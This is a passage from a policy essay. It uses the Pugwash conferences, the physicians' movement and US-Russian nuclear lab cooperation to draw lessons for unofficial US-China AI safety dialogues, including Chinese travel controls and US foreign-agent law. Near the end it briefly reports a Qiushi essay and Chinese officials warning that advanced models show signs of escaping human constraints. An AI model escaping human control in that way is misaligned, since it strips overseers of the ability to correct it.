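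The break left the American group short of money. Paul Rubinson went through its accounts for his chapter on the group in Kraft and Sachse. In 1963 the group wanted $50,000 a year but usually had to manage on about half that. It approached about thirty foundations that year, and at least 22 turned it down. The physicist Freeman Dyson sent $25. In 1967 a fundraiser asked Eaton for $10,000 after all.

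Other donors had political preferences too. In 1960, representatives of the Ford Foundation apparently told the Americans that they would have to replace Rabinowitch with someone more "reliable" to get a grant. The group kept him, and the foundation funded the next conference anyway. The scientists were right to separate from Eaton, whose speeches they could not control, but they underestimated how hard it would be to find other funding.

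### Thomas Dodd's report

In May 1961 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, chaired by Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, published a staff report on the Pugwash conferences. The staff presented the conferences as a tool of Soviet propaganda and the Americans as dupes. They spent twelve pages on Eaton, although the scientists had publicly broken with him eight months earlier. According to Rubinson, Dodd's evidence consisted of favorable articles about Pugwash in left-wing publications such as *The Daily Worker*.

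Dodd also called the Soviet scientists captives of a political dogma, which was closer to the truth than his evidence showed. Fabian Lüscher, another contributor to Kraft and Sachse, found the delegation's instructions in the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Communist Party's leaders approved the delegates, and Vladimir Pavlichenko, officially a translator, watched the others for the KGB. For the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in 1958, the delegates received twelve pages of directives, which covered even scientific questions. They were to maintain that civilian nuclear installations posed no danger, whatever the evidence might show.

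But the head of the delegation, the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, also took ideas back to Moscow. At Lac Beauport the American physicist Leo Szilard suggested that ten to fifteen scientists from the two countries should meet privately to discuss disarmament. In June 1958 Topchiev and two leaders of the Soviet atomic program proposed this to Khrushchev, and the party leadership approved it the same month. The first meeting took place in Moscow in December 1960 and led to the Soviet–American study group that later discussed missile defense. Topchiev could arrange this because he had the party's trust, which he had earned partly by following its directives.

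Topchiev and his colleagues had to satisfy two audiences. The public statement from the 1960 Moscow conference described a "cordial and constructive atmosphere". In their confidential report, the Soviet delegates described repeated arguments with the Americans and assured the party that they had defended its policies. An American who read only the confidential report might have concluded that the conference was useless, although the study group had just met for the first time.

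The archives therefore support Dodd's claim that Moscow directed the Soviet delegates. They don't show that it directed the Americans, and the arguments in Moscow suggest that it did not.

### Officials find a use for the scientists

Dodd's report did little damage at first. In March 1960 George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, had told Rabinowitch that he was "not at all sure about the value of these conferences". By early 1961 the president's science adviser was Jerome Wiesner, a Pugwash veteran. Wiesner had attended the Moscow conference and reported directly to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with John F. Kennedy on a nuclear test ban. He wrote in 1987 that his Soviet contacts had been very important to his efforts to get one.

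In August 1963, the two governments signed a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests. During the Senate hearings, conservatives claimed that Soviet scientists had lied to Wiesner in Moscow while their government was planning new tests, but the Senate approved the treaty. Rubinson judges that the American group's influence peaked around the time of the treaty, though the Cuban missile crisis had also given both governments a strong reason to agree on something.

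Officials had meanwhile begun to consider how they could use Pugwash. In 1963 the British Foreign Office asked whether the Americans intended to plant official views at that year's conference in Dubrovnik. The British embassy in Washington answered that American officials were "very relaxed" but hoped the scientists would turn from disarmament to safer subjects, such as helping poor countries develop.

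By 1965 the State Department was discreetly briefing the American participants, but it sent no representative of its own so that it could disown conclusions it disliked. Officials value the same deniability in track two talks today. This arrangement benefits the government, which can use what the scientists learn and let them take the blame for what they say.

### The cost of independence

The arrangement soon broke down. In September 1964 the scientists met at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia, where one working group unanimously opposed an American plan for a nuclear force that several NATO countries would operate together. The organizers mentioned this in a press release. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior expert on Soviet affairs, wrote to the physicist Bernard Feld, a leader of the American group, that the conference had produced a "one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies".

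The Soviet Union did oppose the plan, but so did many people in the West. The American geneticist Bentley Glass, one of Rabinowitch's closest colleagues, told Feld that Washington was overestimating support for it at home. President Lyndon Johnson soon let the plan lapse. Like some later accusers, Thompson had mistaken agreement with a rival for evidence of the rival's control.

Feld replied that talking to influential East European scientists was worth giving Moscow a small propaganda advantage. His answer was reasonable, but it conceded that Moscow benefited, which was the part of Thompson's complaint that mattered most to officials.

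Johnson had already turned away from Pugwash. When Wiesner and a colleague cabled from Karlovy Vary to ask for the usual presidential greeting, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, refused. A State Department official had warned him that a message could hurt Johnson in an election year "because of congressional criticisms of Pugwashery". But Rubinson found no comments on Pugwash in the *Congressional Record* for 1963 or 1964. He suspects that Dodd was behind the warning. Johnson knew Dodd well and once said he would be "destroyed" if Dodd accused him of being soft on communism. If Dodd was behind it, his report had its clearest effect three years after it came out, when Congress had largely stopped talking about the conferences.

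Feld tried to repair relations at the next conference, in Venice in 1965. He told Rabinowitch that he had taken "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than usual because people in Washington were treating the meeting as a test. But Thompson complained again, and Johnson sent no greeting to the following conference in Addis Ababa, which was about science in developing countries.

The scientists also had to prove that they were not working for their own government. In February 1967 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had secretly funded a wide range of American and foreign organizations. Feld checked and found that several of the foundations the CIA had used had refused to help Pugwash. He joked that the agency must have thought the scientists "either too unreliable or too ineffectual". The group had also turned away a possible participant who was reportedly living entirely on CIA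 money. If it had been less careful, Soviet officials could have made the same accusation against the Americans that Dodd had made against the Soviets.

Several things protected Pugwash. It had national groups in many countries, so Washington could not close it by losing interest. Its best-known members had their own reputations and government contacts. It had also separated itself from Eaton before Dodd attacked. Rubinson concludes that the Americans gave up influence to keep their independence by refusing to censor their Soviet colleagues as the State Department wanted. That is mostly right, although they had made smaller concessions, such as Feld's performance in Venice and the exclusion of Burhop.

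By staying independent, the Pugwash scientists mainly lost access to government. Matthew Evangelista, in the closing essay of Kraft and Sachse, doubts that governments ever regarded the scientists' advice as authoritative, since American officials dismissed it whenever it departed from official policy. The physicist Richard Garwin, a longtime participant, wrote in 1967 that the conferences had "accomplished almost nothing", but added that they had educated people, some of them very important. Pugwash was still meeting in 1995, and some critics were still calling it a communist front when it shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had run it for its first sixteen years.

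### The physicians' movement

International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War chose publicity instead. Bernard Lown, a Harvard cardiologist, and Yevgeny Chazov, a Soviet cardiologist who treated Kremlin leaders, founded it with a few colleagues in 1980. They wanted doctors to tell ordinary people that medicine could do almost nothing for them after a nuclear war. In 1982 Soviet state television broadcast an hour-long discussion of this between American and Soviet doctors, which gave the Americans a far larger Soviet audience than any Pugwash speaker had. By 1985 the movement had more than 100,000 members.

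International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, and journalists and politicians began to look more closely at Yevgeny Chazov, one of its leaders. He belonged to the Communist Party's Central Committee. In 1973 he had also joined other medical academicians in signing a public letter against Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident who won the Peace Prize two years later. Sakharov was now living in internal exile in Gorky, cut off from most visitors. Critics, including West German Chancellor Helmut Kohl, thought it shameful to honor an organization that one of Sakharov's accusers helped to lead.

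The organizers replied that the movement dealt only with nuclear war and that doctors who disagreed about everything else could still work together on that. The Nobel committee added that it had given the prize to the organization and not to Chazov. Both answers were accurate, but neither addressed the complaint about the letter. Chazov had lent his name to a campaign against a scientist for speaking freely, and the movement needed its Soviet members to be able to speak freely.

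The movement survived. Its members had joined because they feared nuclear war, and most presumably did not need to admire Chazov to stay. They were also spread across dozens of countries and did not depend on private access to one government. In 2007 the organization launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won its own Peace Prize ten years later.

Publicity is less suitable for technical talks. The physicians had a simple message that millions of people could understand and repeat. Scientists trying to agree on how to test an AI model for dangerous abilities need to be able to change their minds, which is hard for most people to do in public. But quiet talks give the public no reason to defend them, and few American voters would have noticed if Senator Dodd had managed to shut down Pugwash in 1961.

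### Choices for a convener

The leaders of an AI dialogue have to make similar decisions about their own government, preferably before anyone attacks them.

Participants can brief officials before and after each meeting. Wiesner's report from Moscow was useful because he told the State Department something it did not already know. Briefing officials beforehand is riskier, since they may use the briefing to give instructions. Participants can ask officials which questions they would like answered and what information must stay secret, but they should not let officials approve their papers. A short written record of each briefing would also help participants if someone later accused them of acting without the government's knowledge.

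Conveners should give members of both parties the same account. Opinions about Pugwash did not follow party lines. Dodd and Senator Jennings Randolph of West Virginia were both Democrats, but Randolph praised the 1962 conference's call for disarmament. A convener who briefs only sympathetic lawmakers will have no contacts among the others when they start asking questions. Lawmakers who attend may be tempted to use the meeting in a campaign, so it may be safer to invite their staff instead.

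Deciding what to publish is harder. Publishing names and statements shows that a dialogue has nothing to hide, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety publish both. But most of the State Department's complaints about Pugwash concerned its public statements. Foy Kohler, another senior diplomat, wrote to Rabinowitch in 1967 about a statement he considered one-sided. He understood that the Americans saw such statements as something for the Soviets to take home, but he thought they lowered the conferences' standing. A joint statement on AI is easier to defend if it is limited to technical findings and requests that apply equally to both countries. Participants who want to condemn an American policy can do so elsewhere under their own names.

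Pugwash could not stop Russell from campaigning against the Vietnam War, and in 1967 one American member feared that the group would lose recommendations from senators because of Russell's plan for a mock trial of President Johnson. A convener of AI talks likewise cannot forbid participants to support a domestic bill on data centers. The convener should at least stay out of such fights, although this means that someone who knows a good deal about AI has to keep quiet while Congress debates it.

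Participants can best answer a charge of one-sidedness by criticizing the other government. In a 1968 paper for Pugwash, the American biochemist Paul Doty wrote, "End the Vietnam War. Get out of Czechoslovakia." Chazov's critics would have had a weaker case if Lown and other Western leaders had regularly and publicly defended Sakharov, though Moscow might then have withdrawn its doctors. American participants in an AI dialogue can criticize Chinese censorship or hacking in their own articles. They should not expect Chinese colleagues, who would run much greater risks, to join in. If the Americans never make such criticisms, it will look as if they are staying silent to be invited to Beijing.

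### Scott Bessent in April and September

In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for letting two Chinese scientists advise Americans on regulating AI. Five months later, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for official talks that China called the first dialogue on AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

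The simplest explanation is that Bessent disliked Sanders. He cannot have objected merely to the scientists' affiliation with the Chinese state, because He Lifeng ranks far higher in it than either of them. The subjects also overlapped, since Xue Lan had asked in April for joint work on safety standards and Bessent expected the governments to compare how they test advanced models.

But some of the differences were real. Bessent represented a government that could make an agreement and take responsibility for it, while Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democratic minority, was one senator addressing the American public. Someone who believes only the president should deal with China on national security could consistently support the September talks and oppose the panel. Bessent also had a narrower aim. He wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while the panel was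 about losing control of AI altogether. In May, Semafor reported, he called the United States the "undisputed leader" in AI, whereas Sanders wanted to stop new data centers at home.

Bessent also took care to sound tough. In his November speech he warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times. The sponsor probably mattered a good deal, but nobody can tell how much from a single comparison. It would be a better test if a Republican senator invited the same two scientists and proposed no limits on data centers.

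There is little sign so far that official talks protect unofficial ones, even though it is awkward to call a professor disloyal for meeting Chinese experts when the Treasury secretary does the same. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold the official dialogue, but Senator Cotton cited the Sanders panel in his June 10 request for a Justice Department investigation. House committee chairmen were still pursuing the alleged foreign campaign in late September, just as the official talks began.

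Trump's own position also gives conveners little protection. On the day China announced the first dialogue, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ!" Roytburg took this as a sign that the administration's public position and its private diplomacy did not fully match. If a convener told a congressional committee that the White House supported cooperation on AI safety, the committee could easily quote Trump's words in response.

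The history of Pugwash is also discouraging. Official relations with Moscow improved after the test ban treaty, but Washington became colder toward the scientists. Feld said in 1981 that the conferences had seemed "less and less interesting" during détente because many other channels were open. Once diplomats have their own meetings, they need outsiders less, and they may resent a statement that weakens their negotiating position.

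Members of Congress disagree about the official talks. Semafor published the views of three senators at the time of the May summit. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported a dialogue to work out "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to one but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China was trustworthy and thought talks would probably involve intellectual property theft.

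Three senators are a tiny sample, but they did not split along party lines, so a convener has some reason to approach both parties. Blumenthal's objection would apply at least as strongly to unofficial talks, where company engineers might meet Chinese researchers with no American official present. He would want to know who was attending and what they were allowed to discuss, and he would not learn either from an official dialogue held elsewhere.

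## The other state's control over its scientists

American scientists who lose favor in Washington can usually still attend a meeting abroad. The American Pugwash group kept meeting after President Johnson stopped sending greetings. Soviet scientists could attend only with the Communist Party's approval, and many Chinese scientists now need similar permission. The other state can therefore end a dialogue by withholding permission, even if nobody in the United States has attacked it.

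Something similar happened to the cooperation between American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, which began in 1992 and took American weapons scientists into cities that had not appeared on Soviet maps.

### Russia's closed cities

When the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials feared that someone would steal its nuclear material and that struggling weapons designers would sell their skills abroad. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos who later led the lab-to-lab program with China, proposed joint research to keep the designers in peaceful work. In early 1992, the heads of the two main Russian weapons institutes, in the closed cities of Sarov and Snezhinsk, exchanged visits with their counterparts at Los Alamos and Livermore.

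Talmadge's *Striking a Balance* uses documents and interviews with participants from both countries to compare the scientists' work with their governments' negotiations over how to protect Russia's bomb material. The scientists started with physics, such as experiments on very strong magnetic fields. Meanwhile, the governments took almost two years to agree to improve security on one factory line, which handled uranium too weakly enriched for weapons. In April 1994 the US Energy Department let the laboratories try to secure the material themselves, and within six weeks Hecker was in Sarov signing contracts. By the end of the year, the scientists had largely finished a security system for a building in Moscow where a run-down fence and an unarmed night watchman had guarded highly enriched uranium. This early work cost less than $2 million. By the end of 1996 the scientists were working at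 nine sites.

Talmadge attributes this speed to personal trust and shared expertise. Each group also persuaded its own officials, which Hecker summed up as "you work your government, we'll work our government." The Russian scientists brought the FSB, the domestic security service, into the planning early, which made it less likely to veto a project later. Russian law closed the most sensitive buildings to foreigners, so the two sides agreed on "assurances", such as written certificates from Russian officials and video of the new equipment in use. The Americans accepted less certainty in return for better security in places they could not enter.

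Hecker later edited *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), a two-volume collection of accounts by more than a hundred participants. In his *Epilogue*, he writes that the West's worst fears never came true, since nobody stole or sold a Russian nuclear weapon and little material or knowledge leaked out. He led much of the work he is assessing, and nobody can know what would have happened without it. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) supports the narrower claim that the Energy Department spent more than $1 billion over two decades on fences, cameras and accounting equipment at dozens of Russian sites, and completed much of what it had planned. Roth's *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (2016) reports that Los Alamos and the Sarov institute alone produced more than 400 research papers.

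### How access narrowed

In late 1995 the FSB began to restrict what individual sites could negotiate, and in 1998 it sharply increased its pressure. That year the program's main protector in Moscow, the atomic energy minister Viktor Mikhailov, resigned amid accusations of corruption, and Vladimir Putin became head of the FSB. Former FSB officers moved into senior posts at the ministry, and Russian media carried stories of American spying at the joint sites. Talmadge found that even Americans who had visited many times now had to wait six weeks for a visa.

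*Restoring Collaboration*, a Los Alamos physicist's memoir from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes how Russia tightened its restrictions on American visitors to Sarov. By 2000, Russian officials were refusing to let many American programs into the city, and visitors who did get in could no longer mix freely with the townspeople. In June 2000, while Wen Ho Lee was in jail awaiting trial, the Russian hosts had many questions about his case. When Americans visited in January 2002, Sarov's security staff wanted to take their laptops, but Los Alamos rules forbade the visitors to give them up. The Americans covered the computers in tape and let the Russians lock them in the hotel safe.

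The physicists kept their access when others lost it, often because their hosts in Sarov fought for it. One American who worked on both the physics and a separate program for the closed nuclear cities visited in June 2001. He was apparently the first person from that program to get in for 18 months, and according to the memoir, he presumably got his permit because of his physics work.

American officials share the blame. In 1997 the Energy Department began taking control of the program from its laboratories. The next year it drew up uniform standards without consulting the Russians, then applied them to projects already under way. In 1999 it refused to sign new contracts at six of the most sensitive sites unless Americans could go inside, although the two governments had accepted assurances in writing. Talmadge thinks this confirmed the FSB's suspicion that the Americans had come to gather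 intelligence. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* reported that by 2001 the department was improving security for 192 metric tons of nuclear material, but that Russian secrecy still held up work on several hundred more.

A smaller program with the Russian navy avoided most of this trouble. By January 2001, American teams had been unable to enter 73% of the relevant buildings at Russia's weapons laboratories, but they had entered every one at the navy's nuclear fuel sites, even though the navy's material was just as sensitive. Talmadge points to the program's modest budget, which gave officials in both capitals little reason to fight over it, and to an admiral who eased relations with the FSB. The Russians also insisted on working with the same few Americans throughout. These explanations are somewhat speculative because much of the naval work is still secret, but they fit the experience of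 the physicists in Sarov.

An AI convener could copy the small budget and the stable team, but should not copy the secrecy. Roth reports that the Russian navy made the Americans promise to tell nobody outside the program about the work, including colleagues at their own laboratories. The Americans could make that promise because senior American officials had approved it. If the convener of an unofficial AI dialogue made the same promise to a Chinese ministry, an accuser who discovered it would have real evidence of concealment.

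### After Crimea

In September 2013 the US Energy Department and Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, signed an agreement promising scientists extensive access to each other's most sensitive laboratories. Russia annexed Crimea six months later. The department then banned Russian scientists from its nuclear laboratories and American scientists from visiting Russia, according to The Moscow Times (2016). In December 2014 Russia ended nearly all cooperation on nuclear security. Since then, US law has largely barred the department from paying for new work in Russia.

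*Chill With Russia Brings Nuclear Insecurity* (Oswald, 2015) quotes a Republican congressman who said that Russia had pulled away, while many Russian specialists thought that both governments were at fault. One of these specialists, Anton Khlopkov, found it "humiliating" that Americans still doubted Russia's ability to guard its own material. Hecker's explanation is more useful to a convener. Washington wanted to continue security work but withheld scientific cooperation, while Moscow wanted the science but no longer wanted help with security. Each government treated what the other wanted as a favor to withhold, although both countries needed the science and the security work. AI talks could fail in the same way if Washington came to see safety discussions as a reward for China and Beijing came to see them as a concession to the United States.

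When Putin ended or suspended further nuclear agreements in 2016, he demanded that the United States reduce NATO's military presence in newer member countries, repeal a sanctions law and pay compensation for other sanctions. The scientists had done nothing to cause the breakdown in cooperation, and no nuclear laboratory could have met his demands.

Part of the cooperation survived. Some Russian sites finished their existing contracts, and others continued limited joint work without American money. Hecker (2016) reported that the two countries also kept converting Russian-built research reactors in third countries to uranium that is harder to use in a bomb. But political pressure affected even the memoirs of scientists who had become friends. Hecker had planned to publish *Doomed to Cooperate* jointly with two former directors of the Russian institutes. In 2015 the directors told him that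 political circumstances "would no longer allow" a single book, so they prepared a separate Russian edition.

The United States also lost knowledge of security at Russian sites. By 2020, GAO could learn little about individual sites because Americans no longer visited them. Moscow refused GAO's request to interview Russian officials. Outside experts worried most about theft by insiders.

### Getting permission to leave China

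A professor at a Chinese public university usually needs her employer's consent to attend a foreign meeting for work. She gives the university the invitation, the itinerary and the name of whoever is paying. University officials may send the request to a higher authority, keep her official passport between trips, and expect a report when she returns. Anyone with access to state secrets needs separate approval. A convener can help by sending a formal invitation months ahead that accurately describes the agenda, the other guests and the funding. A cautious administrator might refuse if a donor is unexplained or the subject changes late.

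China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, gives Chinese scientists more reason to be cautious with foreign colleagues. The old law focused on state secrets and intelligence, but the revision also covers other documents, data and materials related to national security and interests, without clearly defining them. It also lets security officials inspect electronic devices and stop citizens from leaving the country if they believe the trip could endanger national security. A Chinese researcher who describes an unpublished safety test may therefore not know whether doing so is illegal, and so has good reason to discuss only published work.

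In early 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly worried that travelers would reveal confidential information or that American authorities would detain an executive to gain leverage over Beijing.

The limits broadened in 2026. Bloomberg reported that top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before going abroad. On September 28 it reported that officials had begun telling some founders and executives that their spouses and children needed permission too, even for short trips. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Bloomberg report, adds that Meta's attempt to buy the startup Manus had increased official fears of losing talent. These reports rely on anonymous sources. 黃 (2026)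 writes in *怕都跑去美國？*, an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, that the measures are not a complete ban and that it is unclear whether they cover every family.

China's new rules on leaving the country took effect on September 15. Officials can bar citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules and their conduct may endanger China's industrial or technological security. People who engage in illegal activities abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders would learn only from actual cases how widely China applied the rules.

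These controls change who comes to a dialogue. In October 2026, a few weeks after the new rules took effect, a Concordia AI delegation of policy and safety specialists could still visit OpenAI in San Francisco. An engineer who had trained DeepSeek's latest model would probably have found it much harder to go. American participants may therefore meet many Chinese experts on AI governance but few of the people who build the most capable Chinese models. This reduces the risk to Chinese company secrets, but it can leave nobody on the Chinese side who knows from experience whether a proposed safety test would work.

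Access inside China has also become harder. In July 2026, members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai. They met officials and think-tank experts, but China's biggest technology companies would not meet them. Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice-chairman, called the refusal "itself a data point" (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*).

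It is unclear whether the refusal shows that Beijing is becoming more selective, as analysts thought, because the companies had their own reasons to refuse. The commission's reports help Congress decide how to treat Chinese technology, and that same month the White House was accusing the Chinese developer Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model. A company lawyer in Hangzhou might have advised against the meeting without hearing from any ministry. Kelly and colleagues, who went to China in April as private experts to discuss safety methods, were received much better. So a convener who wants to meet Chinese developers should probably not bring anyone who advises Congress on sanctions.

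### American warnings seen from Beijing

Chinese officials also suspect foreign influence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development worldwide. He wrote that this would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. China's foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and the state-run *Global Times* called his proposals a "Cold War playbook" (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026).

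The complaint has some basis. Under Amodei's proposals, Chinese companies would have to slow down while they were still behind and short of chips. Senator Warner objected to Sanders's data center bill for a similar reason. But *Global Times* treated the warning as a tactic because a slowdown could benefit an American company, and American accusers made the same mistake about the Sanders panel. Amodei could want to hold China back and also sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and his essay contains evidence for both.

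Other Chinese doubts have little to do with the United States. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a widespread feeling in China that talk of an AI apocalypse is remote and Western. Beijing could respond to a dangerous system by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting whoever was responsible. Confidence in this response seems misplaced for models that anyone can download. In July, Yoshua Bengio told China's main AI forum that developers cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, according to Aaj TV's *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026). Several leading Chinese developers publish theirs. Scientists could usefully discuss this disagreement because it depends more on how the technology works than on whom to trust.

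Some Chinese officials also worry about AI risk. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers described. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that an official AI safety framework warned of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI. The day after China's foreign ministry criticized Amodei, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that China and the United States should build up their dialogue on AI.

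In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. The essay is not a government decision, and Beijing may still reject any American plan to slow AI down. But it gives Chinese scientists some political cover. A professor who warns at a foreign meeting that humans could lose control of AI can now cite the party's own journal, which makes it harder for a rival at home to accuse her of repeating American propaganda.

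Scholars such as Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who both advise the government, had voiced similar worries earlier. Americans who assume that every Chinese warning is propaganda will miss real concern, but the warnings do not prove that Beijing would accept a slowdown, and it probably would not.

### Useful counterparts and empty ones

A scientist under state control can still tell foreigners a good deal about official thinking. The views he repeats with confidence are probably acceptable to his superiors, and if they change from one year to the next, that may show that policy is changing. He can also explain which American proposals would fail in Beijing and why. He is a much worse source on accidents at Chinese laboratories or arguments among Chinese leaders, because discussing either could get him into trouble.

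Silence or absence can also be informative if the convener knows what to compare it with. When the missile officers stayed away from the Pacific Forum's talks in 2019, the Americans could tell that something had changed, though newcomers would not have noticed.

The simplest test of a useful counterpart is whether he can get an answer from his government, even if the answer is no. At the first meeting, the convener can ask a question that the Chinese participants cannot settle alone, such as whether a ministry would let a Chinese laboratory run the same safety test as an American one. In 1994 the scientists in Sarov needed the minister's approval to work on security with Los Alamos, and they got it after a weekend of telephone calls.

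A counterpart should also contribute something that took effort, because a team that only comments on American papers may be there mainly to collect them. In an early US-Russian demonstration, half the equipment was Russian, and the scientists wrote the plan in both languages. In an AI dialogue, a Chinese team might bring its own accident scenario or results from testing a public model.

A host's willingness to defend the dialogue at home is harder to see but just as important. The physicists' hosts in Sarov spent time and goodwill getting them past the FSB. A Chinese institute takes a similar risk when it argues for an exit permit or replaces a missing speaker with someone equally senior. An institute that cancels at the first difficulty and later asks for a joint photograph is probably more interested in publicity than in the dialogue.

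CSIS's talks with CICIR, a think tank tied to Chinese intelligence, showed that none of this requires independence from the state. But an intelligence service that wanted to mislead foreigners would also try to look useful. After each meeting, the American side should therefore record anything it heard that was not already public, and later check it against what China actually did. If the list is still empty after two or three years, the convener should probably find another partner. Judging sooner would be unfair because participants need time before they speak freely.

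State control can also protect scientific dialogue. In July, analysts told Reuters that threatened American sanctions on Chinese AI developers could wreck the talks the two governments had planned for September. The talks took place anyway, presumably because leaders on both sides still wanted them. Chinese scientists with official backing may likewise keep attending meetings during a dispute that would scare off a professor without it.

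### Meeting in a third country

Xiao Qian has suggested meetings in third countries, which would solve part of the problem. A Chinese scientist who flies to Singapore or Geneva doesn't need an American visa or have to worry about being questioned at an American airport. She also looks less like a guest of the rival government. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have met in England and Italy as well as in China.

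But China's newer controls apply to all foreign travel, so a DeepSeek engineer who needs approval to go to San Francisco also needs it to go to Singapore. Officials may grant approval more readily for travel to a neutral country, though no public evidence shows how they decide. Meeting in a third country also could not have saved the US-Russian program, because guarding a storeroom in Sarov required people to go to Sarov. The work on research reactors continued partly because the reactors were in other countries.

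Scientists who join by video, as Xue and Zeng did for the Sanders panel, don't need exit permits. Video suits prepared talks, but participants must assume that someone is recording, and they lose the conversations over meals that Kelly and colleagues found so valuable.

Meeting in China lets more Chinese experts attend but shifts the risk to the visitors. In June 2026 Chinese authorities in Yunnan detained Min Zin, an American political analyst. The US government says China is holding him improperly, while China says he is suspected of breaking its laws. Americans with recent access to government secrets or unreleased AI models should probably stay away. But if a dialogue needs engineers from Chinese companies, a meeting in Shanghai with American academics may work better than one in Geneva that the engineers cannot get permission to attend.

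## What the law permits

American and British scientists do not usually need their government's permission to attend a dialogue abroad. But laws on foreign agents, exports and sanctions limit what they may do for their hosts, share with them, or accept from them. Most ordinary track-two work is legal in both countries. Hard cases usually depend on a participant's relationship with the hosts, which an accuser will describe less favorably than the participant would.

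### Who counts as a foreign agent

The main American law is the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938, largely to expose Nazi propaganda. FARA does not forbid working for a foreign interest, but people who do certain kinds of work for a "foreign principal" must register with the Justice Department within ten days and disclose their contracts and income. Willful failure to register carries up to five years in prison.

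The statute, reproduced in the Justice Department's *FARA Index and Act*, applies to a person only if she meets two tests. She must act as a foreign principal's agent or employee, or "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of one. She must also do at least one of the listed activities inside the United States, such as engaging in political activity, doing publicity work, handing out money in the principal's interest, or representing the principal before the U.S. government. Political activity includes any attempt to influence officials or the public on American policy. A foreign principal need not be a government, so a Chinese university or a professor living in Shanghai counts.

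The word "request" is a problem because Chinese participants often end a meeting by asking the Americans to tell Washington that Beijing is ready to talk. If any request were enough to make someone a foreign agent, everyone who passed that message on would be one.

In its May 2020 guidance, *The Scope of Agency Under FARA*, the Justice Department rejected such a broad reading. It adopted a court's view that a request must fall "somewhere between a command and a plea", and it looks for some power over the person or some sense of obligation on her part. A request is more likely to create agency if the principal asks a particular person to do a specific thing, pays or threatens her, or gives her feedback afterwards. A foreign government may persuade an American of its view without making her its agent.

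One of the department's examples is Billy Carter, President Jimmy Carter's brother. He may sincerely have wanted better relations with Libya, but after he took about $220,000 from its government, officials no longer considered his lobbying independent. The department advised another American that he did not have to register to raise money for a memorial in a foreign country, even though he was that country's honorary consul, because the project was his own idea.

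Many accusers of the Sanders panel ignored this distinction between agreement and *direction*. But the guidance is not binding law. Covington's *FARA* (2026), a law firm's guide, still describes "request" as very broad and says the one court decision that discusses it offers little help. The Justice Department proposed new regulations in January 2025 in *Amending and Clarifying Foreign Agents Registration Act Regulations* (2025). It declined to include the guidance because so much depends on the facts of each case, and recommended asking for an advisory opinion instead. A convener can ask for one only for a meeting it is actually planning.

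### The academic exemption

FARA exempts people who engage "only" in genuine religious, academic, scientific or artistic pursuits. A participant needs this exemption only if she is acting for a foreign principal. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), it does not cover anyone who engages in political activities for or in the interests of that principal. An American paid by a Chinese institute to run a seminar on testing AI models could therefore claim the exemption, but not if the institute also paid her to promote its policy proposals in Congress.

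Inside Political Law's *DOJ Releases FARA Advisory Opinions That Scrutinize Nonprofit Activity* (2022) describes how narrowly the Justice Department reads the exemption. The department told a vice president of a private foreign university to register because he sought American government grants for it. It also told a charity that ran exchange programs to register because a foreign government had set it up to win goodwill. But a professor who gave a foreign government independent analysis of international law did not have to register, since he was not trying to influence Americans.

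An October 2024 opinion is more worrying for conveners. An American nonprofit planned to hold a conference abroad with a foreign research institute, and their contract required the nonprofit to pay the travel costs of American policymakers and journalists. The nonprofit would spend its own money and said it was pursuing its own aims, but the Justice Department told it to register under FARA because of these payments alone, according to Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach* (2026). The department posted this opinion with sixteen others in October 2025 and removed them all within a week.

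The reasoning looks strained, because an organization that pays for its own conference is not obviously handing out money on someone else's behalf. But until a court or the department rejects that reasoning, a convener should avoid promising a Chinese partner that it will fly congressional staff to a meeting. Each side can instead choose and pay for its own participants.

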